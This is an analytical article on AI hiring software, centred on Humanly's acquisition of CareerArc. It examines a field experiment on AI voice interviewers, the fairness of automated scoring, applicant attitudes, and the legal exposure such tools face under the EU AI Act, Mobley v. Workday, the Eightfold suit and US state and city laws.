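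Software also can't create more jobs. Suppose a chain has 100 openings and 1,400 applicants, and CareerArc's posts bring in another 1,400. Each person's chance of being hired falls from about 7 percent to under 4 percent. Humanly's software could reply to all 2,800, but 2,700 still wouldn't be hired. On Freelancer.com, where the number of jobs hardly changed, an application was 45 percent as likely to succeed after ChatGPT's release as before.

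The posts do raise employment when they fill an opening that would otherwise have stayed empty. If the Tucson restaurant has had no cook on Friday nights for two months, one suitable applicant from across the road would help it more than another thousand applications to the chain's head office.

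## What a field experiment found about AI interviews

Humanly supports its case for AI interviews with an experiment on another company's software. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) compared human recruiters with an AI voice agent, a program that holds a spoken conversation, in hiring for customer service jobs in the Philippines. In their latest revision, dated September 2026, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) again report that applicants who spoke to the software were 12 percent more likely to get a job offer. They add that the workers hired this way were no less productive.

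They ran the experiment with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits staff for large American and European companies. PSG supplied the data but had no part in the analysis. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results. Jabarian accepted an unpaid post as PSG's chief AI economist in August 2025, after the study ended.

### Who interviewed and who decided

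The August 2025 version of the paper covers 70,884 applications from 64,556 people, received between March and June of that year. PSG found 67,056 of the applications eligible and randomly assigned 40,103 to the AI interviewer, 13,557 to a human recruiter, and 13,396 to a group in which applicants could choose between the two.

The recruiters and the software used the same guide, with up to 14 topics, and both could adapt their follow-up questions. A full interview took 10 to 20 minutes. The software called itself Anna, disclosed at the start that it was an AI and told applicants that a human would make the decision. Afterwards, applicants took a standard test of their English and analytical skills.

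A recruiter then reviewed the recording, the transcript and the test results and decided whether to make an offer. Recruiters reviewed the interviews they had conducted themselves, and PSG's scheduling system assigned each AI interview to a recruiter, who knew that an AI had conducted it. Before the random assignment, an algorithm had removed some online applicants who gave too little detail about themselves, which affected all the groups equally.

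### Offers, starts and retention

PSG's recruiters expected the software to do badly, but the August 2025 results showed the opposite. In a survey, 61 percent of the recruiters had predicted worse interviews and 48 percent lower retention, while only 13 percent had predicted higher retention.

| Share of all applicants assigned | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
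| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| Still in the job after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

These figures include everyone assigned to each group, even people who hung up on the software, so they already account for refusals and crashes. For every 1,000 applicants, AI interviews led to about ten more offers, ten more starts and eight more people still in the job a month later.

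Retention rose 17 percent because more people started work, not because new employees stayed longer. Among people who started, 82 percent in each group were still there after a month (626 of 763 after human interviews and 2,172 of 2,653 after AI interviews). Chicago Booth describes a 6 percent advantage among candidates who accepted an offer and started, but in the paper that figure covers everyone who accepted, including those who never started.

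Some of the gain did come after the offer. Among applicants who accepted an offer, 73 percent of those interviewed by AI started work, compared with 69 percent of those interviewed by a human. Many new hires in this industry drop out before or during training, so the difference of four percentage points is useful to an employer.

A month is a short time to measure retention in an industry where up to 60 percent of workers may leave each year. *Hiring heroes*, a blog post by Eightfold, which sells hiring software, reports a retention gain of 16 to 18 percent for up to four months. If that is right, the additional hires stayed at about the same rate as the others. This and the productivity result make it less likely that recruiters simply lowered their standards for people they hadn't spoken to.

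### Why recruiters made more offers

Jabarian and Henkel attribute the results to the software collecting better information. It covered an average of 6.8 topics per interview, compared with 5.5 for recruiters, and covered ten or more twice as often. In the 2026 revision, they call this "controlled variance", meaning the interviews kept to a common structure but still responded to each applicant. *When Consistency Beats Intelligence*, an unsigned web article about a January 2026 version, reports that topic order had a correlation of 0.53 with the guide in AI interviews and 0.33 in human ones.

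The transcripts also suggest a simpler explanation. Recruiters often ended an interview early because the applicant failed some requirement, such as living close enough to the office, which the software rarely did.

| How the interview went | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive interview | 39% | 42% |
| Interviewer ended it over a requirement | 25% | 7% |
| Applicant disengaged | 7% | 12% |
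| Applicant unavailable | 9% | 14% |
| Telephone problem | 10% | 11% |
| Applicant refused to talk to an AI | 0% | 5% |
| AI system failed | 0% | 7% |
| Other | 11% | 1% |

PSG was filling jobs at many sites, so someone who lived too far from one office might have suited another. The software spent longer interviewing applicants whom a recruiter would have dismissed after two minutes, and some of them may have turned out to be employable. Humanly's knockout questions, by contrast, end the process early, as the recruiters did, and more reliably.

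Recruiters gave interview scores less weight when an AI had conducted the interview, which counts slightly against the theory that AI interviews were more informative. Among applicants who came to PSG's offices, a one-standard-deviation higher interview score raised the chance of an offer by 9.1 percentage points after a human interview and 4.4 points after an AI interview. Adjusting for differences between applicants, recruiters and jobs changes the figures to 10.0 and 7.1. After AI interviews, recruiters gave more weight to the language test. They may have distrusted a conversation they had not taken part in, even if it was a good one.

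The experiment also changed who reviewed the interviews. Recruiters scored their own interviews, perhaps just after an awkward phone call, but AI interviews were scored by someone who hadn't taken part. On a three-point scale, recruiters gave AI interviews an average of 2.01 and their own 1.90, entirely because they gave AI interviews fewer of the lowest scores. PSG could have tested whether the separate reviewer mattered by asking a second recruiter to review recordings of human interviews. If offers had risen there too, part of the 12 percent increase would be due to the fresh reviewer.

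### From call centres to restaurants

The largest obstacle to applying these results to Humanly's customers is the number of vacancies. PSG's clients needed a steady supply of workers, so its recruiters could make an offer to anyone who was good enough. The Tucson restaurant has one opening for a cook, so it cannot make 12 percent more offers, however well the interviews go. It would gain if the AI interview helped it find a better cook or one more likely to turn up on the first day, or if the job would otherwise have stayed empty. A chain that is permanently short of staff in most of its 200 restaurants is in a situation much closer to PSG's.

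The jobs also differ in what an interview can reveal. Customer service workers talk on the phone in English, so a phone interview in English is practically a sample of their work. Applicants who used a richer vocabulary and more complex sentences were more likely to get offers after human interviews, which is reasonable for a call centre. A restaurant that hired cooks on that basis would turn away good ones. Humanly lets employers choose the traits it scores, but a cook still has to show those traits by talking.

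In other ways the setting is a good match. Both PSG and Humanly's customers fill many similar, fairly low-paid jobs with high turnover, and Jabarian told Chicago Booth that voice AI is probably best suited to high-volume, structured roles. PSG's software dates from spring 2025, and speech and language models have improved since, so a failure rate of 7 percent is probably too pessimistic for a current product. But PSG's supplier is confidential, and Humanly's interviewer has its own questions, scoring and video format, so the good result at PSG is encouraging for Humanly but is not a test of its product.

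The experiment offers little evidence that AI interviews make hiring faster. Among online applicants who eventually started work, the median time from application to first interview contact fell from 0.51 to 0.32 days. But recruiters then took a median of 6.7 days to decide after an AI interview, compared with 2.6 days after one they had conducted. The whole process took 22 days with the software and 19 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Humanly advertises much faster hiring, so its customers may do better, but only if someone reviews the interviews promptly or the employer lets the software's scores replace some of the review.

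The savings are not guaranteed either. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview costs $2.48 in a low-wage country and $6.37 in a high-wage one, while an AI interview costs $1.30 to $3.03, plus $10,000 to set up the system. Humanly's advertised price of $3 to $30 is not directly comparable with these estimates because it includes screening and scheduling. But an employer paying near the top of that range would save money only if its recruiters were very expensive.

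### Consistent questions and automated scores

Humanly's product asks the questions and also scores the answers. The experiment tested only the first of these tasks.

Jabarian and Henkel cite a 1994 review of earlier studies, which found that interviewers judged applicants more accurately in structured interviews, where everyone is asked the same questions. A restaurant manager could get part of this benefit without AI, at no cost, by asking every cook the same ten questions from a printed sheet. Software helps mainly because it keeps asking every question, while a person who has done dozens of interviews may get bored and skip some.

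Automated scoring can also reduce random error. Suppose an interview score is the sum of the applicant's true ability (variance 1), random error from the way the interview went (variance 1), and random error from the scoring (variance 0.5). The correlation between score and ability is then 1/√2.5, or 0.63. Halving the variance of the interview error raises the correlation to 1/√2, or 0.71, and so does removing all the scoring error instead.

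The danger is that scoring software can repeat the same error for every applicant in a group. If it took half a standard deviation off the score of everyone who speaks with a certain accent, and the employer set the cutoff to pass the top 20 percent of other applicants, only about 9 percent of equally able people with that accent would pass. Running the software again would produce the same unfair result. PSG had 131 recruiters, whose individual prejudices would partly cancel out if they differed, but hundreds of employers using a single scoring model wouldn't have that protection.

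Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, reviewed 40 works on AI recruitment and found none establishing that software can safely make the final hiring decision, and none that evaluated usefulness, fairness, privacy and security together. They treat Jabarian and Henkel's experiment as evidence only about one provider and mostly entry-level service jobs, and say it does not support letting software select people by itself. That reading is right for employers too. If the Tucson manager reviews every transcript, she is using AI interviews roughly as PSG did, but the experiment provides little evidence about the result if she opens only the five that Humanly ranks highest.

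*Better Together* (2025) reports a more favourable result for AI later in the hiring process. In a field experiment with 36,862 applicants, AI interviews raised the pass rate in the final round by 20 percentage points. The effect is large, but passing another round of hiring is a weaker measure of success than doing the job well.

*When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (2026), which tested two ways of using AI to screen résumés, gives more reason for caution. One procedure had a model rate each application from two perspectives and averaged the scores. The other used two AI agents and added fixed rules that a strong score elsewhere could not offset. The employer's agent saw only the public job advert. The choice of procedure affected which applications got through as well as how many. Two systems could each pass 20 applicants out of 100 and still pass different people, so an employer that compared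 only the pass rates would miss the difference. The test used invented résumés and had no data on job performance, so it can't show which procedure is fairer. The paper dates from September 2026, so its models are presumably closer to those in current products than PSG's voice agent is.

Humanly could test for this kind of bias without waiting to see how new hires perform. It could take a few hundred interview transcripts, change only the names or a few phrases associated with one group, and score them again. It could also have a chatbot polish the wording of each answer without adding any facts. If the polished versions scored higher, applicants would gain an advantage by using AI, which is a risk now that some candidates read scripted answers during interviews. Scoring the unchanged transcripts twice would show how much of any difference was random.

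### What applicants say and what they did

Surveys suggest that many people dislike the idea of AI assessing job applicants. Stan reports figures from a survey by the recruitment firm Morgan McKinley in seven markets, but gives no sample size. In that survey, 23 percent of people said they would be far less likely to apply for a job if AI were to assess them. In the UK the figure was 28 percent. Only 5 percent would accept a decision made by AI alone, and another 44 percent would accept its decision if a human took part. About half accepted neither or had no opinion.

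In PSG's experiment, 78 percent of the applicants who made a choice picked the AI interviewer. They were choosing only who would ask the questions, and a human made the decision either way. The result is therefore compatible with Morgan McKinley's survey, in which 44 percent of respondents said they would accept that arrangement and only 5 percent said they would accept one in which no human made the decision.

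Convenience also led applicants to choose the AI. It could interview an online applicant immediately, while a recruiter had to find a free slot. The way PSG offered the choice may have mattered too. If online applicants didn't respond to the invitation, the software phoned them, explained how it worked and then asked which interviewer they preferred. Among applicants who made a choice, about 82 percent of those online picked the AI, compared with 69 percent of those who came to an office, where a recruiter asked them in person. The office figure is probably a better guide to what people want when both options are equally easy.

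The applicants were also unusually positive about AI. Most were between 20 and 30, and 47 percent of those surveyed expected AI to affect them positively at work, while 19 percent expected a negative effect. Even among the pessimists, 65 percent of those offered a choice picked the AI interviewer, so people apparently don't need to like AI in general to prefer an interview they can do right away.

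Applicants who chose a human had somewhat better test results, averaging 3.37 out of 6 in English compared with 3.14 for those who chose the AI. An employer that removes the human option might therefore lose some of its stronger candidates. But the difference is small and could partly reflect who dropped out between the interview and the test.

Burleigh (2026), in *Nearly 4 in 10 job candidates have bailed on a hiring round*, reported on a survey in which nearly 40 percent of candidates said they had left a hiring process because it required an AI interview. About 63 percent of American job seekers had had one. Only 5 percent of PSG's AI interviews ended with the applicant openly refusing to continue, but this may understate the reluctance. When the software called, applicants were also five percentage points more likely to be disengaged and five points more likely to be unavailable. If all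 the extra cases were quiet refusals, the total would be about 15 percent. That is still well below 40 percent, but the survey covers every AI interview a person has ever faced, rather than the single interview covered by the experiment.

The experiment also can't measure how many people AI interviews deter from applying, because PSG's applicants had already expressed interest when they encountered the software. Morgan McKinley's 23 percent were talking about whether they would apply at all, and an employer that mentions AI interviews in its job adverts might lose some of those people without knowing.

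Recorded interviews seem to deter far more applicants than conversations do. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with more than 3,000 applicants on asynchronous interviews, in which people submit answers online and nobody responds. Requiring such an interview reduced the number of people who continued their application by more than half, and the drop was largest among women. Many applicants had already left before recruiters and a commercial AI tool scored the answers.

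This is a warning for Humanly, because the phone screening it acquired when it bought Qualifi also collects answers to recorded questions. Humanly's newer AI interviewer responds to what people say, so it is closer to PSG's software. If a restaurant used CareerArc's posts to go from six applicants to twelve, losing half of them would cancel the gain, even if the people who left were no better than those who stayed.

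People who completed an AI interview with PSG were mostly content. They were about as likely to recommend the company to a friend as people interviewed by a human (8.97 out of 10, compared with 8.84), though they found the conversation less natural. Fewer of them reported gender discrimination by the interviewer (3.3 percent, compared with 6.0 percent).

The fall in reported discrimination is promising, but the evidence for it is limited. Only 14 percent of the people PSG invited completed the survey, and the figure for human interviews comes from just 22 people who reported discrimination. If eight of them had answered differently, the rate would have been 3.8 percent, almost the same as for the AI. The question was also about how applicants felt the interviewer had treated them. They could notice a rude remark, but a woman could not tell whether software had scored her lower than a man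 who gave the same answers.

Acceptance also depends on whether people think the employer has a right to decide this way. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) presented 1,919 job seekers with hiring procedures in which AI decided alone, advised a human or screened applicants before a human decided. Three-quarters said AI had evaluated them before. Participants' intention to withdraw averaged 2.5 on a five-point scale and tended to be lower the more legitimate they considered the procedure (correlation −0.46).

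PSG's software told applicants at the start of every call that a person would review the interview and make the decision. An employer that buys Humanly's interviewer could tell applicants the same thing, but it would need enough recruiter time to keep that promise. If 400 people applied and each transcript took ten minutes to review, a recruiter would need about 67 hours.

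## The law on AI in recruitment

From 2 December 2027, an employer that uses AI interviews in the European Union will have to assign trained people to oversee them. The EU AI Act imposes this duty for high-risk systems, meaning those with sensitive uses such as recruitment. The Act dates from 2024, and European lawmakers amended it in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current wording.

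### Which products count as high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Its recruitment entry covers AI systems "intended to be used for the recruitment or selection of natural persons" and gives three examples: placing targeted job advertisements, analysing and filtering applications, and evaluating candidates. The words "in particular" introduce the examples, so other recruitment uses can also count. Humanly already sold software for filtering applications and evaluating candidates. Through CareerArc, it now also owns software that places job advertisements, though it is debatable whether those advertisements are "targeted".

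A company's advertising helps determine its system's intended purpose. Humanly tells employers that its software ranks candidates, so it would have trouble arguing that the software only takes notes.

Article 6 exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it doesn't materially influence decisions. To qualify, the system must be meant to do one of the following:

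- carry out a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished
- find patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews the result
- prepare for an assessment that Annex III covers

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means automatically evaluating someone using personal data, for instance to predict their performance at work. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) explains that a company relying on the exemption must document its reasons, show that the system does not profile people and register it in an EU database.

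| Product | Probable classification | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI interviewer | High-risk | It evaluates and profiles candidates |
| Chat that screens or scores | High-risk | It filters applications |
| Chat that only books interviews | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
| HireSocial posts | Unclear | They may not be "targeted" |
| Job map | Outside the Act | It does not appear to use AI |

The AI interviewer is the easiest tool to classify as high-risk, and it stays in that category even if a manager makes the final decision. In *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, DLA Piper interprets the European Commission's draft guidelines as covering a tool that heavily influences which candidates advance, even if a recruiter formally decides. The software has that influence when a recruiter reads only the ten highest-ranked transcripts.

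Humanly has written that its scoring software adds data on tone and sentiment to the transcript, a feature that may fall under a stricter rule. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that infers emotions in the workplace from biometric data, such as a person's voice, and the European Commission applies the ban to job applicants too. Inferring from an applicant's voice that she is nervous or bored is probably illegal, but analysing the sentiment of her words is probably legal because plain text isn't biometric data.

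The EU AI Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its output. An online form that rejects anyone who ticks "no" to Friday nights follows a rule that a person wrote, so it probably falls outside the Act. Chat software that can interpret "most Fridays, but not the last one of the month" does infer something, and is probably high-risk when it filters applicants on that basis. An applicant who can work three Fridays out of four would therefore have more legal protection if the chat software screened her than if the form did, even though only the software might understand her answer.

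### Are unpaid posts "targeted"?

The Act does not define a targeted job advertisement. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the Act's deadline for the guidelines. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, the draft's examples of high-risk systems include some for targeted job advertising. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* describes a functional test of whether the AI meaningfully shapes people's access to jobs.

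HireSocial's ordinary posts probably don't meet that test. The software publishes a job to everyone who follows a page or an employee, and the social network then determines who sees it. A regulator could still count the posts, because HireSocial matches jobs to particular recruiters' profiles, which affects who hears about each job. The Act's phrase "recruitment or selection" is also broad enough to cover more than targeted advertising. But the exemption for narrow procedural tasks would then be a good defence, because HireSocial doesn't evaluate the people who see its posts.

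When a restaurant chain pays Facebook to promote its best post, Facebook's software chooses the audience, so it fits the Act's wording much better than HireSocial does. Meta would be responsible for the system, and the chain would have duties as its user.

The deal could also change HireSocial's classification. If Humanly used its data on which cooks stay in their jobs to aim posts at similar people, the posts would clearly be targeted, and the software might be profiling their audience. The job map's classification could also change if the map recommended jobs based on what Humanly knows about a visitor instead of sorting them by distance.

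Humanly's tools for existing staff could fall under a separate entry in Annex III, which covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance or helps decide promotions and dismissals. Just sending a new cook a survey after 30 days isn't covered, but scoring her replies so that her manager can decide whether to keep her probably would be.

### Duties of the provider and the deployer

The provider is the company that develops an AI system and sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. If a chain in Europe bought Humanly's interviewer, Humanly would be the provider and the chain would be the deployer.

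| Subject | Humanly as provider | The chain as deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Manage and document risks throughout the product's life | Monitor the system and suspend it if it presents a serious risk |
| Oversight | Build the system so that people can oversee it | Assign people with the training and authority to do so |
| Records | Keep technical documents, and logs for at least six months | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
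| Information | Supply instructions for use | Follow them, and tell applicants about the system |
| Formalities | Sign a declaration of conformity and register the system | None for most private employers |

Providers of recruitment software can check their own compliance before sale, without an outside inspection. They then attach the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods in Europe. This is cheaper and faster than an independent audit but gives applicants less assurance. Regulators can demand the provider's compliance documents afterwards, and the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. For small and medium-sized companies the limit is the lower amount, so Humanly's limit would depend on its undisclosed revenue.

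Employers that are public bodies or private companies providing public services must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it. This could apply to a hospital but not to a fast-food chain.

A deployer becomes a provider, with all a provider's duties, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it. Humanly lets customers adjust its interviewer's persona, and a chain that presented the interviewer to applicants under its own brand might take on many more legal duties than it intended. Humanly could also be both provider and deployer, because it uses the system itself when it interviews people for its own database and charges employers for candidates.

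The amended Act makes it easier to check AI systems for racial bias. This requires data on race, whose use European privacy law normally tightly restricts. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which made the July amendments, extends this permission to deployers and to other AI systems. An employer could therefore rely on it to test HireSocial for bias even if the product isn't high-risk.

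### The delay to December 2027

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the Omnibus came into force on 27 July, six days before that date. For the uses in Annex III, the new Article 113 moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

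In the Omnibus, lawmakers gave two reasons for the delay. The technical standards setting out how to comply were late, and so was the creation of the national authorities meant to supervise companies. Both made compliance more burdensome than expected. These are good reasons, since a company can't easily prove that it meets an unfinished standard, but applicants will wait 16 months longer for the protection.

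The duties don't apply to a system already on the EU market before 2 December 2027 unless its design changes significantly from that date. This gives vendors a reason to launch in Europe early and avoid significant changes after the deadline. Humanly could find that difficult because it is still combining the products of several companies. Connecting CareerArc's posts, the interviewer and the retention data after the deadline could count as a significant change and make the duties apply to the combined product.

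Stan points out that the start date for the transparency rules did not change. They have applied since 2 August 2026, whether or not a system is high-risk. A provider must design its chatbot or automated interviewer so that people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. Employers must also disclose deepfakes, which could include an animated copy of a real manager like the one in Humanly's 2025 demonstration.

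The same rules require providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a way that other software can detect. Products already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply, seven weeks after Stan reported the purchase of CareerArc. Software that only helps with standard editing is exempt, but HireSocial probably does more than that because it writes new captions from job descriptions. If Humanly offers the product in Europe, it took on this duty with the acquisition.

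### When the Act applies to American companies

The Act applies to any provider that sells an AI system in the EU, wherever the provider is based. It also applies to providers and deployers based outside the EU if someone uses the system's output in the EU. If Microsoft, a Humanly customer, used the AI interviewer to fill a job in Dublin, both companies would have duties under it. Humanly would also have to appoint a representative in the EU to deal with regulators.

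The Act has no effect on the Tucson restaurant when it interviews a local cook. A cook in Madrid who applied for the Tucson job would be a harder case. Faegre Drinker warns that the rules may apply to an American company that assesses candidates based in the EU. But the manager would read the score in Arizona and use it to fill a job there, so it isn't obvious that anyone would use the output in Europe.

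### Mobley v. Workday

Most of Humanly's customers have more reason to worry about American discrimination law, which already applies to them. The leading case on hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening platform, and all of them rejected him. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) describes rejections that often came within minutes, and often before anyone at the employer had opened his file. In February 2023 Mobley sued Workday instead of the employers.

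The surviving federal claims concern disparate impact, in which a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a protected group. Applicants don't have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. Under Title VII, the main federal law against discrimination at work, an employer can defend such a practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. A restaurant would struggle to show this for Humanly's interview scores, because Humanly has published no evidence that they predict performance.

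Workday argued that it wasn't the employer. But the federal laws also apply to an employer's agents, and in July 2024 the court allowed Mobley to proceed on that theory. According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, the court found it plausible that Workday's customers had delegated to it their traditional work of rejecting and advancing candidates. Workday could therefore be liable if Mobley proves his allegations, but the court did not decide whether Workday had discriminated or was an agent.

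The theory fits Humanly at least as well, because its software can screen out applicants before a recruiter gets involved. Humanly sells a service that takes over part of hiring, unlike a spreadsheet maker whose customer uses the program to sort applicants by age. CareerArc's posts carry less legal risk because HireSocial doesn't reject anyone.

Humanly's plan to supply candidates for a fee may expose it to liability more directly. Title VII also applies to employment agencies, which find workers for employers. In 2024 the court refused to treat Workday as an employment agency because screening applicants isn't the same as finding them. A company that charges per hire and keeps a database of available cooks would have a weaker argument that it isn't an employment agency.

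### Where the case stands

In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval to a collective action on the age claim, which lets people with similar claims join one suit. More than 15,000 have joined. Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* lists the other claims as race and sex discrimination under Title VII, disability discrimination under federal law, and race, gender and age discrimination under California law.

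Workday has tried to narrow the case in several ways. In January 2026 it argued that the federal age discrimination law protects employees from disparate impact but not job applicants. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts have agreed with that view, while the California trial court rejected it in 2017. The same age claim could therefore succeed in one state and fail in another, which matters to companies like Humanly that sell nationwide.

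Workday also disputed the use of California's civil rights law. According to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*, the judge called this argument "odd" because it could instead expose a Californian company to the laws of all 50 states. In June 2026, Judge Rita Lin denied most of Workday's request to dismiss the amended claims (Fellows, 2026, *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*).

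The dispute is now about whether applicants can sue together. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings of 10 November, in which Workday opposes nationwide classes that it says could include millions of applicants and asks the judge to break up the age collective. Judge Lin will hear both filings on 9 March 2027.

Workday's best argument is that the disputed features may never have been applied to many of the 15,000 applicants. The plaintiffs named 112 employers that had turned on at least one of the features and nearly 500 that hadn't, so about 18 percent of those employers used them. Employers also configure the features themselves, which makes it harder to treat every rejection as the result of one practice.

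Workday also argues, less convincingly, that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from both groups of employers. But most applications fail everywhere. If one group rejected 95 percent of older applicants and the other 98 percent, nearly everyone would report a rejection from both, even though older applicants' chances were two and a half times as good with the first group. Only the rates can show a difference, and Bot Mutiny notes that the plaintiffs' expert lacked the age data needed to calculate them.

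*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) explains that if Workday wins in March, the applicants could still sue individually. Few probably would, because a lawsuit over one job that the applicant might not have got anyway is rarely worth the cost, particularly if the job was as an hourly cook. Humanly therefore has almost as much at stake in the ruling on collective claims as in the agent theory.

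### The Eightfold suit and assessed job seekers

Another lawsuit concerns the information a hiring company stores about people. On 20 January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 federal law that also covers background reports for employers. Epstein Becker Green's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* says they accuse Eightfold of secretly scoring applicants' likelihood of success from 0 to 5. Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) adds that the software allegedly labelled people with terms such as "team player" or "introvert". The case has moved from a California state court to federal court.

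Fortune (2026) compares the claim to the rules for credit ratings. A lender that turns someone down because of a credit report has to tell her so, and she can challenge mistakes in the report. The plaintiffs want the same rights over a hiring score. If they win, an employer would need an applicant's permission before obtaining a report on her, and would have to give her a copy before rejecting her because of it.

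Eightfold disputes the claims and asked the court in April 2026 to dismiss the suit, arguing that it only makes software that employers use to analyse information internally. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), Eightfold says this doesn't make it a consumer reporting agency, the law's term for a company that assembles or evaluates information about people to supply reports to others. The plaintiffs say that Eightfold also collects data from outside the application, such as the social media profiles mentioned in Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026).

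Humanly could use Eightfold's defence for its ordinary product. When a restaurant asks the cook ten questions through Humanly's software and keeps the answers to itself, Humanly resembles a supplier of interview forms. The defence is much weaker for the database of interviewed job seekers that Kumar wants to build. If Humanly interviews the cook once and shows her score to other restaurants, it evaluates a person and supplies the result to others, which is close to the legal definition even if Eightfold wins.

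The law allows damages of $100 to $1,000 per person for wilful violations, without proof of financial loss. At $100 each, claims from 520,000 people would equal the $52 million Humanly has raised in total. At 9,000 interviews a day, Humanly would interview that many people in 58 days. It can reduce the risk of claims by getting clear permission, showing people their records and letting them dispute errors.

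These rights would help the cook most with factual mistakes. She could correct a transcript that turned "I can't start before five" into "I can start before five". A score of three out of five for empathy would be harder to dispute, because there is no agreed fact to compare it with.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have an independent auditor check a tool for bias every year if it substantially helps them decide whom to hire or promote. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool in advance.

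The audit relies on the impact ratio, which compares each group's selection rate with the highest one. Suppose a restaurant group uses an AI interview to choose whom to invite to a trial shift. It invites 50 percent of the men and 30 percent of the women:

30% ÷ 50% = 0.6

Federal agencies have long used a four-fifths guideline, under which a ratio below 0.8 suggests a possible problem. In this example, women would need a selection rate of at least 40 percent to reach 0.8. The ratio alone doesn't prove discrimination. Chance could easily explain the gap if only 20 men and 20 women applied, meaning the restaurant invited ten men and six women, but not if 1,000 of each applied.

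For tools that give scores, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a larger gap among the top scorers. Suppose men and women apply in equal numbers, both groups' scores follow a bell curve, and women's scores average a quarter of a standard deviation lower. About 55 percent of men and 45 percent of women will score above the overall median, a ratio of 0.82, which is just above the guideline. If the restaurant invites only the top tenth of applicants, it will invite about 12 percent of the men and 8 percent of the women, a ratio of 0.64. A careful employer would therefore also calculate the ratio at the cutoff it uses.

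The law has other gaps. The required comparison covers sex and race but not age or disability, so an audit wouldn't have tested Mobley's age claim. The law applies to people who have applied for a particular job, which leaves out CareerArc's posts. It sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.6 can publish the figure and keep using the tool, although the figure might help an applicant who sues under another law.

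Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, or $45,000 over 30 days. But the law only deters employers who expect the city to enforce it, and Mills cites a December 2025 state audit that criticized the city's enforcement. If Humanly published an audit of its customers' combined data, smaller customers could avoid much of the expense of commissioning their own.

### Rules in the states

There is no single American equivalent of the EU AI Act, so a national restaurant chain has to follow different rules in different places.

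| Place | Date | Main rule on AI in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | Enforced since July 2023 | Yearly bias audit and notice to candidates |
| Illinois | January 2020 and January 2026 | Consent to AI analysis of video interviews; no discriminatory effects |
| California | October 2025, with more due in January 2027 | Discrimination law covers automated systems and employers' agents |
| Connecticut | October 2026 | Using AI is no defence to a discrimination claim |
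| Colorado | January 2027 | Notice before use and an explanation after a rejection |

California's rules come closest to adopting the theory in *Mobley*. Under its civil rights regulations, an employer's agent includes someone who recruits or screens applicants for the employer, even through an automated system. The regulations also mention software that directs job advertisements to targeted groups, so HireSocial faces much the same uncertainty in CareerArc's home state as in Europe. Employers must keep the data from such systems for four years. Separate privacy rules, adopted in 2025, require larger businesses to give notice from January 2027 when software replaces human judgement in hiring.

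Illinois law affects Humanly's video interviewer most directly. Before an employer uses AI to analyse an applicant's video, it must explain how the AI works and get the applicant's consent. It must delete the video within 30 days if the applicant asks, and may share it only with people whose expertise or technology it needs to evaluate the applicant. The limit on sharing is a serious obstacle to reusing one restaurant's interviews for another, although Humanly might avoid it by interviewing people on its own behalf. Since January 2026, Illinois has also banned the use of AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring, and the use of postcodes as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic. A job map that shows nearby openings should be legal, but a chain that screened out applicants by postcode could be breaking the law.

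Colorado has replaced its 2024 AI act with a less ambitious law. The act would have required companies to take care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but it met strong industry criticism and a federal legal challenge, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, before the original took effect. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the new law drops that duty, though ordinary discrimination law still applies.

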